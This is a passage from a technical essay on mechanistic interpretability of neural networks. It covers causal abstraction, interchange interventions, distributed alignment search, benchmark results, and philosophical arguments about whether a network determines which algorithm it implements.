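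A game console's behaviour comes from a general-purpose chip and a program in memory, so even a full account of the chip would leave out the game. A network's weights contain whatever program there is, which makes the network a fairer target for these methods. But engineers designed the chip in tidy modules, and a trained network may not be organised that way.

Using the experiment to support the whole argument is a problem because Jonas and Kording judged each method by whether it led towards the textbook account of a processor, which is itself an abstract computational description. Any account without such a description automatically fails that standard. They also mention another standard, from an essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, in which understanding a system means being able to fix it, but they did not test the methods that way. A list of transistors whose failure stops a game might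 be quite useful to a repairer who could replace them one by one.

The experiment is better evidence that abstract ideas help people search. Jonas and Kording write that they could have looked for adders if they had known that the processor contains them.

### Causes with the right amount of detail

The third premise is about which differences matter. Marr (1982) illustrated it with bird flight, which he thought nobody could understand by studying only feathers. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) retells the example and says one should start with aerodynamics. Someone who knows what lift requires can work out that a feather's shape and stiffness matter and that its colour doesn't. The paper also uses flocking as an example. Birds in a flock may follow a rule such as steering towards the average heading of their neighbours, and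 nobody would find this rule by examining a single bird.

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed a related principle of proportionality, which Woodward later adapted to interventionism. It holds that a cause should contain enough detail to account for its effect, and no more. In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. "It was scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "it was coloured" is too general, because she would have ignored a blue one.

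More formally, let $x$ be the detailed state of some part of a system, $y$ the effect, and $v = f(x)$ a less detailed variable. Then $v$ is proportional to $y$ if

$$y = g(f(x))$$

for some function $g$ that gives a different $y$ for each value of $v$. The equation ensures that no detail left out of $v$ makes a difference. The condition on $g$ ensures that $v$ contains no idle detail. For the pigeon, $x$ is the exact shade, $v$ is whether it is red, and $y$ is whether she pecks.

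The same test applies to the heads that detect the repeated name in the GPT-2 circuit. Their full output, a vector of hundreds of numbers, is too detailed a cause, because Wang and colleagues could replace it with output for a different repeated name and change the result very little. "The sentence contains a repeated name" is too general, because it stays true when the name's position changes, even though that change had a large effect. The position of the name's first occurrence is nearly proportional, but not exactly, since changing the name did have a small effect.

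How close is close enough depends on the effect one wants to explain. If the effect is which of the two names scores higher, position may be all that matters. If it is the margin between their scores to three decimal places, many small contributions matter and the proportional cause becomes much more detailed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision, and add that one also has to choose how to measure precision.

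This is awkward for the argument, because different aims require different precision. They note that a rough explanation might be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a very precise one. Assurance needs a general description more than the other aims do, but it may also be the aim for which omitted details matter most.

### Abstractions that are not computational

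The peg and the feathers show the value of abstraction, but neither example involves computation. The width of a peg is a geometric variable, and lift is a physical one that a bird doesn't have to calculate. Proportionality doesn't favour computational variables either, since redness is a property of the triangle. The third premise therefore needs a further reason that applies to neural networks.

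One possible reason is that a network can treat very different inputs alike. GPT-2 small handles sentences about "Mary and John" much as it handles sentences with other pairs of names, although the tokens and their vectors differ. In all these sentences, one name occurs twice and the other once. A geometric description could also be proportional, if the model chose the second name whenever a certain vector pointed in a certain direction. But to predict which new sentences would make the vector point that way, a researcher has to know what the direction represents.

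Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this kind of explanation representational. Such an explanation treats an internal component as having the function of carrying information about something outside the network. They distinguish the component, such as a direction, from its content, such as the language a text is written in. Many writers use "feature" for both, which makes it easy to mistake finding a direction for establishing what it represents.

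Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, add that something counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent. If a direction represents that a text is French, then copying the relevant state from a run on French text into a run on English text should make the model process the English text as if it were French.

This defence justifies describing a network with variables that represent something, but not describing it as an algorithm. A researcher could answer many what-if questions from a list of labelled features and their effects, without knowing the order of the model's steps. They would need that order to predict, for example, what happens when an early step fails and a later one receives the wrong value.

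Some questions about networks have abstract answers that involve no computational variables. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and, much later in training, begins to get new examples right. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a general solution is more efficient than memorisation because it reaches equally confident answers with smaller weights. Training that penalises large weights therefore comes to favour the general solution. This efficiency is abstract, but the network doesn't compute with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the explanation doesn't fit their definition of mechanistic interpretability, because it rests on a hypothesised measure rather than real components.

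A defender could restrict the third premise to questions about how a finished network produces its outputs, excluding questions about how training produced the network. This is reasonable, but the defender would then give up the claim that explanation in general needs computational variables. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives another reason for caution. It classifies explanations by their level of organisation, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalisation, and applies the scheme to in-context learning and grokking. An explanation's level of abstraction would be only part of such a classification.

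### Mechanisms that leave detail out

Many philosophers of mechanism think an explanation can be both abstract and mechanistic. A mechanistic explanation describes parts, what they do and how their organisation produces the phenomenon, but it doesn't have to include everything about the parts. Levy and Bechtel (2013) argued that biologists often explain by describing a pattern of organisation, such as a feedback loop, while ignoring most properties of the molecules in it. Boone and Piccinini (2016) argued that abstraction lets mechanistic explanations capture what many particular mechanisms have in common. Craver and Kaplan (2020) denied that mechanists want as much detail as possible. In their view, an explanation needs the details relevant to the contrast someone is asking about.

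Williams and colleagues apply this tradition to neural networks. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms, so a part that one explanation treats as simple may need an explanation of its own. A neuroscientist can take a neuron's firing for granted, or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Both accounts are mechanistic, and the lower-level one isn't more real. Williams and colleagues therefore reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist. They also recommend studying higher levels, because researchers can't know a part's role without knowing what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole.

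If this is right, a good explanation can omit details and still be mechanistic. The second premise is then true only of an exhaustive list of details, which mechanists never wanted. But the reply supports much of the argument's conclusion, because on this view explanations still need some abstraction. The remaining dispute is whether that abstraction must be computational. For example, the account of the GPT-2 circuit without role names is abstract in Levy and Bechtel's sense but not computational.

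The mechanists Kaplan and Craver proposed in 2011 that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components and activities of the real mechanism, and the links between the variables correspond to causal relations. By this standard, an algorithm that predicts a network's outputs but matches nothing inside it does not explain them. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* warns that the requirement may be too strict for computational neuroscience, because it seems to demand a fairly direct match between parts of the model and parts of the mechanism. A strict reading could also rule out good explanations of neural networks, where a variable may be spread over thousands of neurons.

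### Definitions for neural networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the required match. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate states also match the model's activations at each layer, over a chosen set of inputs. Two programs that sort a list by different methods would be behaviourally faithful to each other but not explanatorily faithful. They cite an account of a small network that does modular addition as an example of an explanation that meets the stricter standard.

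Their definition requires an explanation at the algorithmic level, and they want it detailed enough to turn into a program and run. They also hope for explanations at Marr's computational level. This fits badly with their exclusion of purposes, because the computational level includes an account of why the function suits the task.

The standard assumes there is something for the explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the *ur-explanation*, the ideal account of the model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned, and they argue that each model has only one. They adapt an argument for believing in unobservable things such as electrons, which says it would be a miracle if our best theories predicted so well without being roughly true. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if a network generalised so well without representing real structure in the world. If a researcher's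 explanation then predicts the activations at every layer and stays accurate under interventions, it would be another miracle for that explanation to be far from the truth.

This is a reasonable argument that good predictions are evidence of real structure, but a much weaker one for a single correct description, because two descriptions at different levels could both predict well. Williams and colleagues reject the search for one true way to divide up a network. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect different decompositions to serve different purposes, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

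The definition also leaves open how to match an abstract step to a network's state. A step such as "remove any name that occurs more than once" has no activations of its own, so someone has to decide which part of GPT-2's state represents the remaining names before measuring how closely the step matches a layer.

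## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

An *alignment map* is a function that matches parts of a network's state to the variables of an algorithm that they stand for. Under the theory of *causal abstraction*, a network implements an algorithm if, roughly, changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the matching part of the network have matching effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers this as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

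### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable's value from the values of others. Running the model means setting the inputs and applying the rules in order. A computer program can be written this way, and so can a neural network, whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. In this sense, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. The open question is whether a simpler causal model describes the same system.

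A standard example is a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the two objects match in both pairs or in neither. The answer is yes for circle, circle, star, star and for circle, star, moon, sun, but no for circle, circle, moon, sun. Psychologists use the task to test abstract reasoning. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, pigeons so far haven't done it, and some researchers argued that neural networks could not learn to do it for new objects.

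The obvious algorithm has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, and three further variables:

- $B_1$ is 1 if $A_1 = A_2$, and 0 otherwise.
- $B_2$ is 1 if $A_3 = A_4$, and 0 otherwise.
- $C$, the answer, is 1 if $B_1 = B_2$, and 0 otherwise.

An *intervention* overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value. Suppose the first pair differs and the second pair matches, so that $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 1$ and $C = 0$. If we force $B_1$ to 1, the rule for $C$ still applies and $C$ becomes 1, although the objects in the first pair still differ. An interchange intervention forces a variable to the value it takes on another input. The input the model is running on is the *base*, and the input that supplies the forced value is the *source*.

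### Intervening and translating in either order

Let $L$ be the network and $H$ the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the resulting state. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Both routes have to give the same result.

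Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition requires the network and the algorithm to give the same answers. They must still agree after someone changes their intermediate steps.

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables. *Causal Abstraction* proves that any such alignment combines three operations: ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and merging values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish. Treating scarlet and crimson simply as red, in line with Yablo's principle of proportionality, is an example of merging values.

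### A network small enough to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a network for hierarchical equality with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

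If the first pair matches, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero. If it differs, one of them is positive. Their sum, $d_1 = h_1 + h_2$, is therefore the size of the difference in the first pair, and $d_2 = h_3 + h_4$ is the size of the difference in the second. The second hidden layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 - d_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(d_2 - d_1)$, $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output adds these four numbers with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

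$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big)$$

An output of zero means that the pairs are alike, and a positive output means that they are not.

The minus signs on the last two weights are essential. With +0.99, the network would output 1.98 instead of 0 when both pairs differ. The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* also subtracts these terms. When the inputs are only 0 or 1, the network would work without these terms. They matter when other numbers represent the objects, because both pairs can then differ by unequal amounts. For example, with differences of 0.3 and 0.7, $|d_1 - d_2|$ is 0.4, and subtracting 0.99 brings the output back to zero.

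The alignment map matches each input with its counterpart in the algorithm. It matches $B_1$ with the units $h_1$ and $h_2$, and sets $B_1$ to 1 if the two units are equal. It matches $B_2$ with $h_3$ and $h_4$ by the same rule, and sets $C$ to 1 if $y$ is zero. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

Now suppose we copy $h_1$ and $h_2$ from the source 0, 0, 1, 0 into the base 1, 0, 1, 1.

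| | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second hidden layer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Output $y$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | not alike | not alike | alike |
| Algorithm's $B_1$, $B_2$, $C$ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "alike", and it does, although neither input gives that answer on its own. The algorithm also predicts when a swap will have no effect. If the source's first pair is 0, 1 instead of 1, 0, the swap changes both hidden units, but $B_1$ is 0 either way, and the answer stays the same.

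A single swap is weak evidence that a network implements an algorithm, but in a small network a program can try every swap. *Causal Abstraction* has a larger version of the example that uses three shapes, which give 81 possible inputs. Each intervention combines a base input with two source inputs, one for each intermediate variable, so there are 81 × 81 × 81, or 531,441, interventions. The paper comes with code that confirms that the network and the algorithm produce the same outputs under these interventions.

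The definition covers only states that some input can produce. Suppose we force both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be 1 while the second pair matches. Under the map, equal units mean that the first pair matches, so the predicted answer is "alike", but the output is 0.02, which means "not alike". This doesn't count against the algorithm, because at least one of the two units is zero on every input. However, the algorithm may not predict the network's output in states that never arise naturally, such as when researchers push a feature to ten times its normal maximum.

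### Why trained networks need a change of basis

The network above is easy to align because people chose its weights. In a trained network, variables usually share neurons, so no group of neurons matches just one variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that has only two hidden units. It computes whether two inputs are both true, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

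$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are true and at most 1.28 otherwise, so it is always right.

Suppose we guess that $h_1$ stands for the first input and $h_2$ for the second. We run the network on the base input 0, 1 and copy in $h_1$ from the source input 1, 1. The algorithm now has two true inputs, so it outputs "true". But the copied $h_1$ is 0.60 and the original $h_2$ is 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

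The guess fails because the hidden units encode the inputs in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. If we rotate the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates exactly equal the first and second inputs. If we then swap the first coordinate and rotate the vector forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the network outputs "true". The network does implement the algorithm, but the algorithm's variables don't correspond to single neurons.

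Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation in two stages. The network's variables are first redescribed in other coordinates without losing information, and the new variables are then grouped to match the algorithm's. The definition depends on which redescriptions are allowed, because abstraction has been proved to become trivial if any map is allowed. Allowing only rotations is a fairly strict choice.

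### Learning the rotation

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one by trial and error. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis, with some coordinates left over for activity that has nothing to do with the algorithm's variables. Each training step goes as follows:

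1. Pick a base, a source and a variable of the algorithm.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its value on the source, and record the answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two activation vectors.
4. Replace the coordinates assigned to the variable in the base's vector with those from the source's vector, rotate the result back and finish the run.
5. Adjust the rotation so that the network's answer moves closer to the algorithm's.

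If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, $R$ is the rotation and $P$ selects the variable's coordinates, then the network continues from

$$h^* = R^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Only $R$ changes during training, while the network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. The researcher still has to choose the layer to search and how many coordinates to give each variable.

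Researchers usually measure this with *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions after which the network outputs what the algorithm predicts. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score is ordinary accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues trained small networks on hierarchical equality until they solved it perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data. They then searched for the two equality variables, $B_1$ and $B_2$, by learning a rotation of the networks' activations. In the first layer, this search reached a score of 1.00, where chance is about 0.5. The best assignment of variables to groups of neurons found by direct search scored only 0.60, and the assignment closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. By the third layer, the learned rotation scored near chance, as expected if the network had already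 combined the two comparisons.

They also tried an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the final step. It also gives the right answer on every input, but it scored at most 0.55. The test can therefore distinguish between algorithms that always give the same outputs. Each score is the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

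A perfect score can be misleading about what a network has computed. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether someone in a taxi is in a car. They found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car"). But a second rotation split those coordinates into one part for each word, with a score of up to 0.98. At that point the model held the two words but had apparently not yet computed the relation between them. When they tried a similar split on the equality network's variable for the first pair, the score stayed at chance, so that network had replaced the objects with a record of whether they matched.

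As a control, they applied the search to untrained networks with random weights. The search failed in small networks, but the score rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A large enough network contains so many random mechanisms that the search can find some that happen to behave as the algorithm predicts.

### Four algorithms for checking a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca is long out of date, but earlier work of this kind had covered only small models trained for one task. They prompted Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. They used only ranges between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made too many errors on others. Even on these ranges, it was right only 85%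 of the time.

They compared four algorithms that always give the right answer:

| Algorithm | What its intermediate variables record | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 |
| Both bounds | whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 |
| Midpoint | the midpoint of the range | 0.70 |
| Whole range | the two bounds together | 0.72 |

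A random rotation scored about 0.50 for the first two algorithms and 0.60 for the last two, so the midpoint and whole-range algorithms did only slightly better than a random rotation. A score can exceed Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85 because a swap sometimes corrects an error.

The results are good evidence that Alpaca compared the price with the bounds instead of measuring its distance from the midpoint. They don't distinguish between the two successful algorithms, which are compatible because the lower-bound algorithm includes the comparison with the upper bound in its final step. Neither algorithm explains how Alpaca compared 3.50 with 1.30, since both treat that comparison as a single step.

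The alignment also held up in new conditions. Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51, where it scored 0.95, as high as before. An alignment for both bounds still scored 0.83 when they added irrelevant text before the instruction, and the same when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". These tests also helped rule out chance structure. In a randomly initialised model of the same size, the search reached up to 0.69, about the score from always guessing the most common answer, but that alignment scored zero on every transfer test.

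Wu and colleagues warn that a failed search doesn't prove that an algorithm is absent. The model might represent a variable in a way that no rotation can isolate, or it might use an algorithm that nobody thought to test.

### Starting from features instead

In distributed alignment search, researchers start with an algorithm and then look for its variables in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". Researchers using sparse autoencoders usually do the reverse, finding features first and then asking what they do together. If features were the natural units of a network's algorithm, the variables of a correct algorithm should be easy to find among them.

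Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) tested this in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods with four tasks and five models. In one part, each method divides a model's activations into features and matches some of them to a variable the researchers chose. The benchmark then changes the variable's value in those features and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons.

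The comparison is uneven because distributed alignment search uses the algorithm's predictions to fit its directions to the variable, while an autoencoder learns its dictionary before anyone names the variable. We would therefore expect distributed alignment search to win. The autoencoder's tie with single neurons is more informative, because the main reason for training an autoencoder is to get better units than neurons.

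On these tasks, the features did not directly provide the algorithm's variables, and someone who had only the list of features would have had trouble working out the algorithm. Another autoencoder might still provide them. Features may also be useful for finding algorithms, since the benchmark looked only for variables that people had proposed, and a network may use others. Distributed alignment search doesn't discover algorithms either, because someone has to propose one before the search can begin, as with the adders in Jonas and Kording's processor.

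*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on the benchmark, methods that used non-linear functions to find variables brought substantial improvements. One explanation is that some variables don't lie along straight directions. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the order of magnitude along that direction, so no rotation can separate two occurrences of the same symbol. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such variable in a large pretrained language model. The other explanation is that a more flexible map can match more algorithms, including some that the network doesn't implement. We can't determine from better scores alone which explanation is right.

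### Degrees of faithfulness

The exact condition either holds or fails, and for a large network it almost always fails somewhere. *Causal Abstraction* therefore turns it into a measure of how closely the two routes agree:

$$\underset{i \sim P}{S}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)),\ \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures the similarity or distance between two states, $P$ sets how often to try each intervention, and $S$ summarises the results, for example as an average or a worst case. The researcher has to choose all three.

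Whether a simplified model counts as accurate enough can depend on whether we use its average error or its worst error. Suppose a detailed model adds two whole numbers, and a simplified model rounds each number down to a multiple of ten before adding. We compare the simplified total with the true total, also rounded down to a multiple of ten. For 17 and 25, the simplified total is 30 and the rounded true total is 40. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to ten or more, and in those cases the simplified total is ten too low. The average error across all 100 pairs is therefore 4.5, but the worst error is 10.

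Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A score of 0.9 could mean that the two disagree at random one time in ten, or that they always disagree on one particular kind of input. The difference may not matter much for predicting typical behaviour, but it matters a great deal for assurance, so *Causal Abstraction* allows for requiring perfect agreement on some inputs and less on others.

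A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as if they matched, and otherwise follows the equality algorithm. An algorithm that included this exception would describe the network perfectly. But Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the plain algorithm may explain more, partly because it is simpler. It also lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair. We couldn't say that using the algorithm with the exception, because the network follows that algorithm without error. Always choosing the closest fit will produce a list of exceptions, which for a large network may not be much shorter than a full description of the network.

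### Finding where an algorithm holds

One way to avoid this is to keep the simple algorithm and state which inputs it covers. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They start with inputs that the model answers correctly and a candidate alignment that scores well below 1. They run an interchange intervention between every pair of inputs, in both directions, and connect the pair if the algorithm predicts both results. They then look for large groups in which at least 98% of the possible connections are present, and train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

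One of their tests used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model. Each prompt contained ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The candidate algorithm finds the position of the right statement in the list and then retrieves the name from that position. Only 24% of the possible lines were present overall, but the algorithm worked well when the answer was in one of the first three statements or the last, and badly when it was in between. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by examining each position by hand.

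Li and colleagues could then predict from a prompt whether the algorithm would apply. The algorithm scored 90% on inputs selected by a rule based on the statement's position, and 98% on inputs selected by a classifier that used sparse autoencoder features. Features can thus help predict when an algorithm applies, even though in the benchmark they were no better than neurons at representing an algorithm's variables.

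The groups can also help improve an algorithm. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to compute the formula "(P and Q) or R", showing it only inputs and correct answers. In one layer, a direction that seemed to represent the final answer scored 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, and swaps mostly worked within a group and failed between groups. "P and Q" was always false in one group, so the answer was R, and always true in the other. This suggested that the algorithm needed a separate variable for "P and Q". Repeating the procedure on that variable showed that P was one of its parts. The evidence favoured "(P and Q) or R" over the equivalent formula "(P or R) and (Q or R)", which the model could have learned instead.

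A high score within a group can also be almost no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Li and colleagues looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's state that represents the language spoken in a city. Their best candidate scored only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer as English, so the algorithm passes even if the swap has no effect. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the candidate doesn't represent language in general. The result for Gemma is stronger because the algorithm predicted a different answer whenever the two prompts asked about different positions.

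The method needs a candidate algorithm to start from, and most of the algorithms Li and colleagues tested had a single intermediate variable. If an algorithm has several interacting variables and each is slightly wrong, there might be no large group of inputs on which the whole algorithm works. The method also discards the inputs the model answers wrongly, which are often the ones an engineer looking for safety problems most needs to explain.

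## Whether a network settles which algorithm it implements

Under causal abstraction, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on an alignment map, and someone has to decide which maps to allow. If the allowed maps let every network implement every algorithm, we learn nothing about a network by finding an algorithm in it. Abstract descriptions would then be too easy to find for understanding to consist in having them. Philosophers encountered this problem long before interpretability researchers did.

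### Rocks, walls and programs

Hilary Putnam, who devised the example of the peg, argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that steps through a limited set of states. In 1992 John Searle similarly claimed that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

Suppose a program passes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's atoms keep moving, so its exact physical states at four successive moments, $r_1$ to $r_4$, all differ. If we map "$r_1$ or $r_3$" to A and "$r_2$ or $r_4$" to B, the rock also passes through A, B, A, B.

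David Chalmers replied in 1996 that such a mapping covers only what the rock happened to do, while a program also determines what would have followed from other states. He added that a program's state usually has several components, so an object that implements the program needs a separate part for each component, and these parts must affect one another as the components do. Causal abstraction makes similar demands precise by testing interventions on separate variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that many philosophers presumed such causal demands would defeat the triviality arguments.

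### A theorem about unrestricted maps

The demands are not enough on their own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered alignment maps that can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that with such maps, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
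- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second assumption is realistic for transformers. Sutter and colleagues show that it almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore numerical rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

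An algorithm with one intermediate variable shows why the theorem is plausible. The alignment map can store each input's number both in the coordinates that stand for the variable and in the remaining coordinates. Swapping the variable from input 17 into a run on input 42 then leaves 17 in the first set of coordinates and 42 in the second. No single input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations we like. We choose activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output after the same swap. Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives a perfect score.

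As with the rock, whoever builds the mapping has already done the program's computation. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and produce an output when required.

Some networks do rule out some algorithms, however. The hand-built equality network in the previous section breaks the second assumption because its first hidden layer records only differences. If the objects are 0 and 1, the first pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 produce the same hidden state. Suppose an algorithm instead stores the first object and does all the comparing later. Under that algorithm, replacing the stored object with a 1 would make the pair 0, 0 unequal and leave the pair 1, 1 equal. But the hidden states are identical, so no map from that layer can produce both results. When a layer has discarded information that an algorithm needs, the network doesn't implement the algorithm at that layer.

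### Perfect scores from random networks

A theorem can guarantee that a map exists even if no one can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps with a small reversible neural network instead of the usual rotation.

The first experiments used networks trained on hierarchical equality. With rotations, the score for the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiments, but with the flexible map it was nearly perfect in every layer. The apparent finding about where the network merges its two comparisons therefore depended on the choice of map. Even in a network with random weights, the score with the most flexible map was above 80%.

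The algorithm that stores the first object scored about 50% with every kind of map. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the experiments to show how hard the theorem's maps are to learn, but they were hard to learn only for that algorithm. Sutter and colleagues suspect their map was too small, since the first object's identity still seemed to be present in the activations.

They then tested Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training, on sentences about who gave what to whom. Their algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then answers with the other name. Only the two larger models they tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the flexible map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models cannot do the task, so the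 theorem doesn't apply to them, and the map must have supplied the ability they lacked.

The result depended heavily on which names the test used. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low.

### The dilemma

These results create what Sutter and colleagues call the *non-linear representation dilemma*. If researchers allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. But if they allow only linear maps, such as rotations, they may miss variables that a network uses but encodes non-linearly, as in the small recurrent networks that store a symbol's position as an order of magnitude.

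An older debate about probes raised a similar problem and ended without an agreed answer. A simple probe may miss information that is present, while a complicated one may itself learn to compute the property.

Some evidence favours linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer flexible map scored close to perfect at every stage of training, while the linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's performance, which began to improve around training step 3,000. A method that finds the algorithm only once the model can do the task looks more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored above the model's accuracy, so these maps may be learning part of the task too.

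### Several algorithms in one small network

Even very strict maps can match the same network to more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough for a program to try every possibility, and matched variables only to groups of neurons, without any rotation. The main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas agree on every input but have different intermediate steps.

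The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tested two XOR algorithms and found perfect alignments for both, 159 in all. They also started from the network instead of an algorithm, and found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these had about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid alignment. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In large models, far more tasks share the same neurons, which may reduce the ambiguity, but nobody can check this by trying every circuit.

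The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. A network might do the same computation twice, in which case both explanations would be correct. Two different algorithms with perfect scores are harder to reconcile. But researchers can sometimes tell equivalent formulas apart. In GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found evidence for "(P and Q) or R" over an equivalent formula.

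### Spurious pathways

An alignment can also be wrong even if it is unique and linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search for an alignment can combine two directions that are unrelated in the model's own computation. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. Combining them makes it look as if the property controls the output.

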